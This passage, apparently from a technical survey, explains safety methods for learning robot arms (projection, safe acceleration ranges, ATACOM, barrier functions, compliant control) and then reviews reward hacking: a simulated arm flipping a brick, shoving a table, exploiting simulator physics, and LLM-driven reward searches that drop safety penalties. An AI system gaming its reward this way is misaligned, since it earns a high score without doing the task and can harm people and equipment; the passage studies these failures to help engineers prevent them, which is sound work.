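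The penalty in the last row of the table is a common remedy, and it grows with the distance the projection has to move a proposal. Markgraf and colleagues tested such penalties on a pendulum, a simulated quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. The penalties usually raised the return. They slightly lowered it for one of two algorithms in the navigation task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles, and a large weight seriously hurt performance on the pendulum. An engineer who adopts projection to avoid choosing a penalty weight may therefore still have to choose one, but a bad choice now reduces the return rather than letting unsafe commands through.

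### Leaving room to brake

A command can satisfy every limit now and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the joint from the first example is turning at 1 radian per second, 0.15 radians from its end stop, and its motor can slow it by at most 5 radians per second squared. A further step of 0.10 radians passes the check, since it leaves 0.05 radians before the end stop. But stopping from that speed takes 1²/(2 × 5) = 0.10 radians, so the joint will hit the end stop whatever the next command is.

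Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, raised this objection to *OptLayer*. Their program computes a range of accelerations for each joint that always leaves at least one safe choice at the next decision. It finds the upper end of the range as follows:

1. It treats the limits on position, velocity, acceleration and jerk separately, and computes the highest next acceleration that each of them permits.
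2. For the position limit, it assumes that the joint will then brake as hard as the acceleration and jerk limits allow. It solves for the acceleration that brings the joint to its end position at exactly zero speed.
3. It moves the switching points of this braking manoeuvre to the times at which the policy makes its decisions, because the command can't change in between.
4. It takes the smallest of the four accelerations.

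The lower end follows in the same way. The policy outputs a number m between −1 and 1, and the program converts it to an acceleration:

a = a_min + (1 + m)/2 × (a_max − a_min)

If the safe range runs from −4 to 1, an output of 0.5 gives an acceleration of −0.25. As long as the range has some width, different outputs produce different accelerations, so this method avoids action aliasing.

Kiemel and Kröger tested it on a simulated seven-joint KUKA arm, with a reward for moving all the joints as fast as possible. They compared it with two penalties. The hard penalty set the reward to zero when a joint exceeded its position or velocity limit. The soft penalty reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed 50% of either limit. The table gives results from 1,000 episodes per trained policy, with speeds and positions as fractions of their limits.

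| Decisions per second | Method | Average speed | Episodes with a violation | Highest position | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Safe range | 0.91 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 240 | Soft penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 240 | Hard penalty | 0.71 | 52.7% | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 20 | Safe range | 0.88 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | Soft penalty | 0.44 | 1.2% | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| 20 | Hard penalty | 0.58 | 41.5% | 1.14 | 1.69 |

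The safe range was safer and faster than either penalty. The task suits the safe range unusually well, because the fastest motion swings each joint from one end of its range to the other, which the soft penalty discourages. The hard penalty was also mild, since it never made the reward negative. A better-tuned penalty could have narrowed the gap, but it would not have guaranteed zero violations.

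The calculation takes about a tenth of a millisecond per joint. It handles each joint separately, so it doesn't prevent collisions or excessive torque, which Kiemel and Kröger addressed in later work. It also doesn't limit force, so it wouldn't protect the block.

### Moving along a limit

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", handles limits that involve the whole arm. It gradually changes what the policy's outputs do as the arm approaches a limit. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, extended it to a wide range of robots. The method has five steps:

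1. The engineer writes each limit as a function k that is negative when the robot is safe, for instance 5 centimetres minus the distance from the elbow to the table.
2. The program adds a slack variable μ, which measures the room left, so that k + μ = 0.
3. It computes how each joint's movement would change every k.
4. It finds the combinations of joint movement and slack change that keep k + μ at zero. These make up the tangent space. Close to a limit the slack can change only slowly, so the remaining movements run almost parallel to the limit.
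5. The policy's outputs set how far the arm moves in each of these directions. A correction term pushes the arm back if it has drifted over a limit.

For one joint moving straight at one limit, the algebra lets through this share of the requested speed:

share = α² / (1 + α²), where α = e^(βμ) − 1

The engineer chooses β, and a lower value starts the slowdown earlier. With β = 10 and μ in radians, the joint moves at 98% of the requested speed when 0.2 radians from the limit, 75% at 0.1, 30% at 0.05 and 1% at 0.01. An elbow just above the table can still move sideways at full speed, because that doesn't change its distance from the table.

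Liu and colleagues simulated a TIAGo++ service robot that had to reach goals close to a table or inside a shelf. Each task had 34 constraints, covering joint limits and collisions with the furniture, the ground and the robot itself. A neural network estimated the distance to the furniture from nine points along the arm. A collision ended the episode with a penalty of 1,000. One baseline, soft actor-critic, could learn safety only from this penalty. Another, SafeLayer, corrected a command only if it would break a constraint.

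After 2 million training steps, ATACOM outperformed both. It also outperformed a hand-written controller that used the same safety method but moved straight toward the goal and got stuck at joint limits and around the furniture. The safety method keeps the arm away from the shelf, but the policy still has to learn how to get around it.

In a simulation where the robot delivered a cup while a person moved nearby, it still collided an average of 9 times in 2 million training steps. The researchers then ran trained policies on the physical robot and saw no collisions in 25 shelf trials or in 25 trials with a person who ignored the robot. Success rates were 90% for each shelf target and 96% for the cup. A motion-capture system supplied the positions of the person and the objects, and Liu and colleagues say the method needs perfect perception and an arm that follows its commands closely.

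ATACOM also slows movement away from a limit. In the one-joint example, a joint 0.01 radians from its limit can move away at only 1% of the requested speed. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed this side effect by ignoring any limit the robot is commanded to move away from. In simulated air hockey, a seven-joint arm then learned faster, hit the puck harder and scored more often. Except early in training, violations were mostly no higher than before. The faster strokes could still cause small violations, because the robot model left out motor torques and the low-level controller.

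### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h measures how far the robot is from a limit. It is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. Every command has to satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −κh

where κ is a positive number. If h is a joint's distance from its end stop, the rule caps the joint's speed at κ times that distance. With κ = 5 per second, the joint may approach at 1 radian per second from 0.2 radians away, at 0.5 from 0.1 away, and not at all at the stop. A program usually enforces the rule by projection. *OptLayer*'s collision limit has the same form, since the permitted approach speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance.

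The choice of κ assumes that the motors can brake hard enough. To follow this speed cap, the joint has to decelerate at κ times its speed, which is 5 radians per second squared at 1 radian per second. If the motor can manage only 3, the joint can't slow down fast enough to follow the cap. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, describe designing constraints that respect such motor limits as an open problem.

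Contact force is harder to limit in this way. For the block, h could be 20 minus the measured force in newtons. When the arm presses on a surface with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the force rises each second by 2,000 times the arm's speed. With κ = 5, the rule therefore allows 5 centimetres per second at first touch and half that speed at 10 newtons. But before contact, moving the arm doesn't change the force, so the rule allows any speed. An arm arriving at 50 centimetres per second would add 50 newtons in the twentieth of a second before its next command.

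Zhang and colleagues point out that a single barrier function often stops being valid when a robot goes from free motion to contact, or from sticking to sliding. The engineer then needs a separate limit on approach speed, and the robot needs the block's position.

*Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space* (2026) applies barrier functions to a hand that already holds its object, so it doesn't have to handle the change from free motion to contact. The filter keeps the force at each fingertip above a minimum, so the finger doesn't lose contact, and below a maximum, so it doesn't squeeze too hard.

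*ContactRL* limits kinetic energy, which works before contact as well. The program caps it at 0.30 joules, or about 0.8 metres per second for the study's mass of 0.93 kilograms, and scales down any faster command. In 360 trials, a physical arm took small objects from the hands of 12 people with measured forces below 10 newtons, well under the study's limit of 50. The trials don't show how much the cap contributed, because the policy had also learned to use little force, with a median peak below 10 newtons in simulation without the cap.

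An energy cap limits force only if the tissue is soft enough. In the spring model from the ISO calculation, a forearm with a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre would experience √(2 × 0.30 × 40,000), or about 155 newtons, if it absorbed all 0.30 joules. The researchers chose the energy budget empirically, so their guarantee is stronger for speed than for force.

### Compliant control

Impedance control limits force without a map of the surroundings, by making the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its commanded position:

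force = K × (commanded position − actual position) − D × velocity

K is the stiffness and D is the damping. The arm that pressed with 20 newtons when the block caught on a seam had a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre. At a stiffness of 500, it would have pressed with 5 newtons. If the program also keeps the commanded position within 2 centimetres of the actual one, the steady force at that stiffness can't exceed 10 newtons, whatever the policy outputs.

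The first impact can still exceed this limit, because it depends on the arm's speed and moving mass. A softer arm is also less accurate. When pushing a block that needs 2 newtons of force, the gripper trails its commanded position by 4 millimetres at a stiffness of 500 and by 1 millimetre at 2,000. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a direct conflict between controlling position and controlling force. They give it as one reason most learning methods for contact tasks output target positions, forces or stiffnesses and leave the motor torques to a conventional controller. If the policy can choose the stiffness K, the force limit holds only when K has an upper bound.

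Rigid industrial arms can achieve a similar effect with admittance control, which measures the contact force and shifts the commanded position in response. Compliance reduces the contact force when the policy makes a mistake, but it doesn't prevent the mistake. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues used admittance control in half of their peg-insertion versions, and the simulated arm still collided hundreds of times during training.

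### Wrong models and unexpected contact

All the methods that predict the effect of a command depend on an accurate prediction. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues tested this with ATACOM on a simulated KUKA arm playing air hockey, by giving the program a wrong value for the arm's maximum speed. When the value was too low, the arm generally violated the limits less often but hit the puck more slowly. When it was 10% to 50% too high, violations increased because the program relied on movements the arm couldn't make. Even with the correct value, 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation, mainly because the program issued only 50 commands a second and the arm didn't follow them exactly.

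The same study's trials on a physical arm are some of the best evidence that action-level limits make learning on hardware possible. A policy that scored on 87% of attempts in simulation scored on only 12% on the real table. After 3,000 more episodes on the real arm, about 24 hours of practice, it scored on 71%, and the largest constraint violation in the evaluations stayed close to zero. The constraints covered the joints and the space around the table, but not how hard the mallet hit the puck.

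Errors in the program's model of the scene can be just as harmful. If a camera system estimates the table's height as 2 centimetres too low, an arm with a 1-centimetre safety distance can hit the table without the program registering a violation. The program also can't keep the arm away from an object missing from the model, such as a cable lying across the table. Where no reliable model exists, a robot has to depend on learned predictions, as in *MoDem-V2*. Someone also has to translate an instruction like "do not exceed 5 N on cable", an example from Zhang and colleagues, into a limit the program can check.

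Moving obstacles add another source of error because the program needs their velocities. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues simulated a point robot among ten obstacles that moved in fixed patterns at up to the robot's top speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in 90% of episodes when it was given the obstacles' exact velocities, 64% when it estimated them from noisy positions, and 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary.

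### Conflicting limits

The robot in that test sometimes collided even with exact velocities, because no available movement satisfied all the constraints active at once. The same conflict can occur with an arm. If it is pressing a block against a wall with 19 newtons when a person's hand approaches from behind, moving forward would break the force limit and staying still would break the distance limit.

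When the limits are incompatible, a projection has no solution, so the engineer has to decide beforehand what the arm will do. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues point out that ATACOM still returns a command, a least-squares compromise between the constraints, while a standard barrier-function solver returns none. But that compromise breaks at least one limit, and a person's hand gets no priority over a block unless the engineer has built that in.

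The in-grasp filter's optimisation always has a solution because the filter can reduce the forces that move the object to zero while the hand keeps the forces that hold it. Setting every finger force to zero would also satisfy the upper limit, but the hand would drop the object.

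## Errors in the hand-written task reward

The penalties, budgets and limits described so far do not change the task reward that the engineer wrote. If that reward measures the wrong thing, a robot can earn a high return and stay within every limit without doing its task.

A reward function can score only what a program can measure, so the engineer has to choose a measurable stand-in for the intended result. In block pushing, this is the distance between the block and the goal. A shorter distance means a better push when the arm pushes the block in the ordinary way, but training also produces many other movements and reinforces any that shorten the distance, even if the task remains undone. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute it to mistakes in specifying the task, not to flaws in the learning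 algorithm. A better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate shortcut that a poorer one would miss.

### Flipping the brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. A sparse reward of 1 for stacked bricks taught the arm nothing, so the researchers added rewards for the stages along the way:

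| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers approach the first brick | up to 0.125 |
| First brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Held brick approaches the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks are stacked | 1 |

Popov and colleagues used the brick's height as a sign of grasping, reasoning that the brick could be 3 centimetres above the table only if the arm was holding it. But while they were designing the reward, the program measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the underside, which normally rests on the table. Turning the brick over raises the underside without a grasp.

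Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of a stacked brick would also require its top to be above its underside and its underside to line up with the top of the other brick. A designer can easily forget one of these conditions. For the grasping term alone, measuring height at the brick's centre would remove most of the gain from flipping. With the corrected reward, the final policies stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

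Flipping a plastic brick is harmless, and this one was simulated. Flipping a full cup would spill its contents, possibly without exceeding any force limit.

In another failure, the arm picked up the brick but never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. Suppose 100 steps remain, an attempt to stack takes 10 steps during which the arm earns nothing, and a failed attempt earns nothing afterward either. Holding the brick earns 100 × 0.25 = 25, while a successful attempt earns 90 × 1 = 90. Without discounting, the attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 25/90, or 28%, of the time. A policy that has only just learned to grasp is unlikely to succeed that often.

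Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without the intermediate rewards. They started each training episode at some point along a successful run, so the arm was sometimes only moments from finishing. The plain reward of 1 for stacked bricks was then enough, and there was no grasping term to exploit. This method requires a person or an existing controller that can already do the task.

### Moving the table

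Rewarding only success doesn't rule out reward hacking. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list compiled by Krakovna and colleagues, includes a 2018 user report about FetchPush, a simulated task in which an arm slides a block to a target position on a table. The arm achieved the goal by moving the table.

According to OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, the standard reward in this family of tasks is −1 at every step until the robot reaches the goal, within some tolerance, and 0 from then on. The Farama Foundation's documentation defines the goal as three coordinates for the block's final position. If those coordinates are fixed in the room and not on the table, as the report suggests, the block can reach the goal by riding on a moving table. The training method, hindsight experience replay, may have made this behavior easier to find. It learns from failed attempts by treating the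 block's final position as if it had been the goal, so an accidental shove of the table becomes an example of success.

The block-pushing reward from the first section has the same flaw if the simulator measures distance in room coordinates. Suppose policy E shoves the table with its forearm and never touches the block. It earns the same 10.7 for progress and success as an ordinary push, and the effort penalty reduces its return to perhaps 10.3. Only force on the block counts as a violation, so policy E scores 10.3 at every penalty weight, while policy A scores at most 10. Its return also exceeds 9.44, the best A, B and C could achieve within the budget of 0.10. Since policy E's safety cost is zero, the algorithm lowers the Lagrange multiplier to zero.

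The list doesn't include a repair. One option is to measure the block's distance from a mark on the table, which doesn't change when the arm shoves the table. Another is to attach the table to the simulated floor. Without a repair, shoving the table would be more dangerous on a real robot than flipping the brick. A sliding table could trap a person against a wall, and if the table were bolted to the floor, pushing it would load the arm's joints.

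### Exploiting the simulator

Even a correct reward can lead to the wrong behaviour if the simulator allows something physically impossible. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts from machine learning researchers of surprising behaviour, and treats flaws in the environment separately from flaws in the objective. In one account, simulated agents playing hide-and-seek pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall and out of the play area. The simulation ran in MuJoCo, the physics engine that Popov and colleagues used for their brick-stacking task.

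Many such errors occur because a simulator calculates motion in small time steps. Suppose a gripper moves at 1 metre per second and the simulator checks for contact every hundredth of a second. The gripper can then be a centimetre inside the block before the simulator detects a collision. If the simulator models the contact as a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, that overlap stores ½ × 2,000 × 0.01² = 0.1 joules that no motor supplied, enough to slide the half-kilogram block about 5 centimetres towards the goal. Simulated creatures in *Specification Gaming Examples* gained energy the same way, by sinking into the floor between time steps.

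On a real arm, the policy would still make the fast stroke, but without the free energy. The spring model from the first section, with the same stiffness and an assumed effective mass of 10 kilograms for the arm, gives a peak force of about 31 newtons when the arm hits the block at 1 metre per second. The policy would fail at the task and exceed the force limit.

Simulators that a neural network has learned from data also have errors. Dharna and colleagues cite an experiment in which a policy practised the video game *Doom* inside such a simulator. The policy learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, but this doesn't work in the real game. A robot arm that practises in a learned simulator of its workspace could exploit errors too. *MoDem-V2* reduced this risk by giving lower scores to plans on which its networks disagreed.

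Training on hardware avoids simulator errors, but it can still find shortcuts. In another account, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a physical circuit and scored it on producing a steady oscillation. The best circuit worked as a radio, amplifying signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation.

### How often experts write the wrong reward

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, half of whom had most recently designed a reward for a robotics task. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Seven had seen a trained agent exploit a loophole in that reward, and only four reported no suboptimal behaviour.

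Of 24 respondents, 20 (83%) saw suboptimal behaviour. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, report that 89% of practitioners had suboptimal rewards. This matches 31 of the 35 boxes that respondents ticked, but one person could tick several. Eleven of those ticks were also for changing the learning algorithm or its settings, so the figure doesn't measure bad rewards alone.

In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent had to eat as often as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For 16 of the 30, the best policy under the submitted reward failed the task in at least one layout.

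Most participants ranked the situations from best to worst and assigned rewards in that order, without considering how rewards add up over an episode. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the ranking looks sensible.

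The agent can earn more by staying at the water than by making even a lucky trip to the food. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent arrives without getting thirsty. It eats for about ten steps before thirst sets in, then walks back hungry and thirsty. The trip earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 over 28 steps, while staying at the water earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. Popov and colleagues' arm held on to its brick for a similar reason. If a robot can collect the reward for an intermediate stage at every step, it has a reason to stay at that stage.

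Booth and colleagues also found that people overfit rewards, tuning them to work with one learning algorithm so that they work poorly with others. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the actual task. Changing only the discount factor or the learning rate changed the ranking almost completely, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones). For 107 rewards written by participants, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward scored about 232,000 with one standard algorithm and 107 with another.

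Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) made the same mistake. They had tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The scores cover all of training, so they partly reflect how fast an agent learned as well as what it learned. The study also used a grid world, which is far simpler than a robot arm, though that makes the error rate more worrying.

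An engineer who tunes a reward with ordinary PPO can't assume it will still work with a safe reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO-Lagrangian or CPO. Comparisons between safety methods that share one task reward are also less reliable, since the reward may happen to suit one of the algorithms.

### Failures that appear as the learner improves

A reward can also pass every test and then fail after an upgrade. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each and compared the flawed reward with the true one. The study has no manipulation tasks, but its three types of flaw also apply to arms:

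| Flaw | Example from the traffic simulation | Equivalent for an arm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Too small a penalty for force |
| Wrong quantity | Average speed instead of commuting time | Height of the brick's underside instead of a grasp |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Force measured only on the block |

For five of the nine rewards, more capable learners did worse on the true reward, and in four of these cases the drop was abrupt. When the reward was average speed, small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway with little disruption. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the slip road, which kept the many cars already on the motorway moving. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commuting time because the stopped car never arrived.

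The flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so checking their correlation would not have revealed the flaw. Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector whose results they list scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%. However, four of the nine flawed rewards did no such damage, and because the researchers chose the flaws, the proportion is weak evidence of how often real rewards fail.

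A robot arm could become more capable through a larger network, longer training or more precise commands. In the traffic simulation, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the flawed reward stayed about the same. An engineer who makes such a change therefore has to watch the robot again, even if the reward function hasn't changed.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a test on a simulated reaching arm, with a bonus deliberately added to the reward in one region of the workspace. Random movements were very unlikely to trigger the bonus. Once a target happened to fall inside that region, a standard learning algorithm consistently found the bonus, and its return on the original reward ended up lower than that of a learner trained without the bonus. A short test run could easily have missed the flaw.

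### Harms that nobody listed

A safety cost can stop an agent from exploiting a reward error that the engineer knows about. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a cleaning agent that could either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The reward came from a sensor that counted cells without visible dirt. Trained on this reward, the agent covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each piece covered and 1 for ending the episode while still carrying a piece, and subtracted twice this cost from the reward. With this change, the agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces.

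Osei used a fixed penalty weight and no cost budget. The second agent also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch, so the cost may not deserve all the credit. The more useful result is an exact equation for this grid world:

rise in sensor reading = pieces delivered + safety cost

If a program enforces a hard limit of K on the cost, the agent delivers at least the rise in the sensor reading minus K. This guarantee holds because the cost includes every way of raising the reading without delivering anything. If the agent could also raise the reading by sweeping dirt under the bin, at no cost, the guarantee would fail.

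Designers of real tasks can't list every possibility. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) illustrates this with a navigation robot whose designer never considered lava. When the robot encounters lava, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless output, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive in. A cost budget likewise covers only what the designer thought to include. The budget for force on the block doesn't stop policy E from shoving the table. The engineer can add a cost for moving the table, but the arm may then drag a cable or knock over a glass.

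A reward can also fail to penalise a listed harm because the robot's sensors don't detect it. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded speed and penalised hits on its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. Similarly, an arm with a force sensor only at its wrist would miss a collision at its elbow.

Broader limits prevent more of the harms that nobody thought of. Sliding a 20-kilogram table with a friction coefficient of 0.3 takes about 59 newtons, so a 20-newton limit on every part of the arm would prevent the shove even if the engineer had never considered the table. The limit wouldn't stop the arm from gently pouring water onto a circuit board. Blocking actions can also fail to prevent their results. In another case from the list, researchers disabled an arm's gripper, and the arm learned to hit a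 box in a way that forced the gripper open.

The broadest rule would forbid the robot to disturb anything outside its task. *CriticHack* (2026) tested a version of this rule on robots that learned from a neural network's scores of camera images, setting the reward to zero whenever an object that the instruction didn't name moved. The rule failed on a drawer-opening task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers and lost their reward. Very high collision penalties cause a related problem. In *Trajectory First* (2025), they produced policies that never touched the button they were supposed to press.

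A more selective repair worked better. After each simulated attempt, the program returned all objects not named in the task to their starting positions and scored images of the restored scene, so the robot gained nothing by moving the wrong object. In one stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82%, and none of the three training runs ended with the robot stacking the wrong object. On a physical robot, policies trained this way had a wrong-object failure rate about 13 percentage points lower and the same success rate. But the repair doesn't discourage accidental damage, such as knocking over a glass on the way to the right object, because the program undoes it before scoring the attempt.

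## Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write reward functions. These are still short programs that a person can read, and an ordinary algorithm such as PPO still trains the policy on them. But an engineer who tunes a reward by hand watches the robot between attempts and may notice that it rams a block. An automated search tries hundreds of reward functions and compares them only by task score, so harm that doesn't lower the score can go unnoticed.

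### The Eureka loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, used the language model GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. The engineer gives their system, Eureka, a short description of the task, the simulator's source code without its reward, and a program that computes the task score. For the two-handed manipulation tasks, the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The search then has five steps:

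1. The model reads the description and the code, which lists the quantities a reward can use, such as fingertip positions. It writes 16 reward functions. Some contain bugs, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
2. A program trains a separate policy on each working reward function.
3. The program computes each policy's task score and keeps the reward function whose policy scored highest.
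4. It summarises that training run in text, listing the task score and the value of every reward term at intervals.
5. The model reads the winning reward and the summary, then writes 16 revised versions. It can change a weight, rewrite a term or add a new one.

The researchers ran five searches of five rounds each per task, generating 400 reward functions for each task. When the model received only the task score, without the term-by-term summary, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

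An example printed in the paper shows the loop correcting a mistake. A hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first reward added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand earned more by staying away. A revision replaced this term with e^(−10 × distance), which is highest at contact. But the revised code also contains a new mistake. It penalises spinning the object faster than 0.5 radians per second by

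0.2 × e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

which shrinks as the speed grows. The penalty is 0.2 just above the threshold, 0.016 at 1 radian per second and almost zero at 2. A policy can avoid most of it by spinning the object faster.

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who designed 29 simulated tasks. Eureka's rewards did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. They matched or beat the human rewards on 15 of the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks. A simulated five-fingered hand also learned to spin a pen after it had practised turning the pen to random orientations.

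The PPO settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage in the comparison. Eureka also had an advantage, because its search had 400 attempts and chose among them by the same score that the researchers used for the comparison. The results show that a language model with a lot of computing power can find rewards that teach a task better than an expert's. They don't show whether the resulting policies are gentle, because the score for the manipulation tasks records only success.

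Generated rewards can also be harder to review. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few correlated negatively yet produced much better policies. A reviewer therefore can't treat an unusual design as a sign of error.

### Two ways to keep people involved

Language to Rewards, also from 2023, gives the model less freedom. One model call fills in a template that describes the desired motion, and a second turns the description into code that calls reward terms engineers wrote beforehand. The model chooses among these terms and sets their parameters, so an engineer could in principle require a force term. But the restriction hurts performance on harder tasks. Ma and colleagues built a version whose terms came from the human rewards, and it matched Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but did much worse on tasks with complex hands.

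In Text2Reward, the language model writes rewards as free-form code. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes the method as generating rewards from a user's instructions and the environment's code, then refining them with continuing human feedback. A person watching the robot can object to rough handling even if no program measures it.

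### How selection removes safety terms

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pointed out a problem with Eureka's selection step. A policy can often get a higher score in simulation by over-exerting the robot's motors or moving unnaturally, so the search favours reward functions without safety terms such as a torque penalty.

In the running example, suppose the task score is the return from the original task reward. Eight of the model's 16 reward functions include a force penalty strong enough to produce policy B, and the other eight produce policy A. Policy A scores 10 and policy B scores 9, so the program keeps a reward that produced A, and the model revises it to write the next 16 versions. If the model adds an effective force penalty again, the resulting policy scores 9 and the program rejects that reward again. This can happen even if the language model has no bias against safety,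 because the simulated block doesn't break and the simulated motors don't wear out, so pressing hard never lowers the score.

Selection removes only the penalties that change which policy has the highest return. At a weight of 1, the force penalty still leaves policy A with the highest return, so a reward with that penalty also scores 10 and can survive selection. An engineer who finds the force term in the final code may wrongly conclude that the policy limits its force.

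In one experiment in the original Eureka study, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and told the language model in words what to change, instead of relying on the task score. The resulting policy ran a little slower than the policy from the automated search, so a search that ranked policies by speed would have rejected it. But its gait was safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

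*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that could make the problem worse. The system stores reward terms separately so that its search can reuse good ones. On ten simulated two-handed tasks, its average success rate was 71%, against 66% for Eureka with the same current language model. The system weights each term partly by the language model's judgement and partly by the correlation between the term's value and task performance during training. A force penalty would be zero until the arm learned to reach the block, then grow as the arm learned to push and performance improved. The correlation would therefore be negative, which would lower the penalty's weight. Liu and colleagues did not test safety terms, so this is a prediction from their formula.

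Some safety terms should survive selection because they help with the task. The collision penalty in the peg-insertion study of 2020, for example, made learning faster. An engineer can also use a task score that counts only successes without a violation, as in the insertion study described earlier, so the search would keep the force penalty. The engineer still has to think of the harm beforehand, and the simulator has to measure it.

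### Asking for safety in the prompt

DrEureka keeps Eureka's loop but adds safety instructions to the task description. For a four-legged walking robot, Ma and colleagues asked the language model for a steady torso, smooth leg movements, small changes between commands, and joints that avoid their limits. They also considered adding safety terms to the finished reward, but decided against it because someone would have to define the terms by hand, and a term that was too large could make the robot overly cautious.

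The second half of the system prepares the policy for real hardware through domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties during training so that the policy can't rely on their exact values. A program changes one property at a time and records the range in which the first policy still succeeds. The language model then narrows these ranges. For friction, it narrowed the range from 0–10 to 0.5–5. The model proposed 16 sets of ranges, and the researchers trained a policy on each and ran all 16 on the real robot.

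The robot had to walk along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second:

| Reward | Randomised physics | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human design | Human design | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka, no safety instructions | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With safety instructions | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| With safety instructions | Human design | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| Full DrEureka, average of 16 | Chosen by the model | 1.66 | 4.64 |
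| Full DrEureka, best of 16 | Chosen by the model | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The second and third rows are the fairest test of the safety instructions, since neither policy trained with randomised physics. Without the instructions the robot didn't walk at all, and with them it nearly matched the human design. However, each row is based on one generated reward function, and generated rewards vary a lot even when the prompt stays the same. The table also measures walking rather than damage, so it is only indirect evidence for the instructions.

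Another test showed that safety terms in a reward do not guarantee safe behaviour. The researchers kept the reward with its safety terms but asked the model to choose the ranges of physical parameters for training without telling it where the first policy still worked. On the real robot, 15 of the 16 resulting policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way, because the safety terms had shaped behaviour only under the physics used in training. Many immediately triggered the cut-off that protects the motors. This cut-off, which is not part of the reward, stopped the robot.

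DrEureka's manipulation test used the LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with 16 joints. It had to rotate a cube in its palm for 20 seconds, sensing only its own joint angles:

| Policy | Rotation (radians) | Time before the cube fell (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Human design | 3.24 | 20.0 |
| DrEureka, best | 9.39 | 20.0 |
| DrEureka, average | 4.67 | 16.3 |

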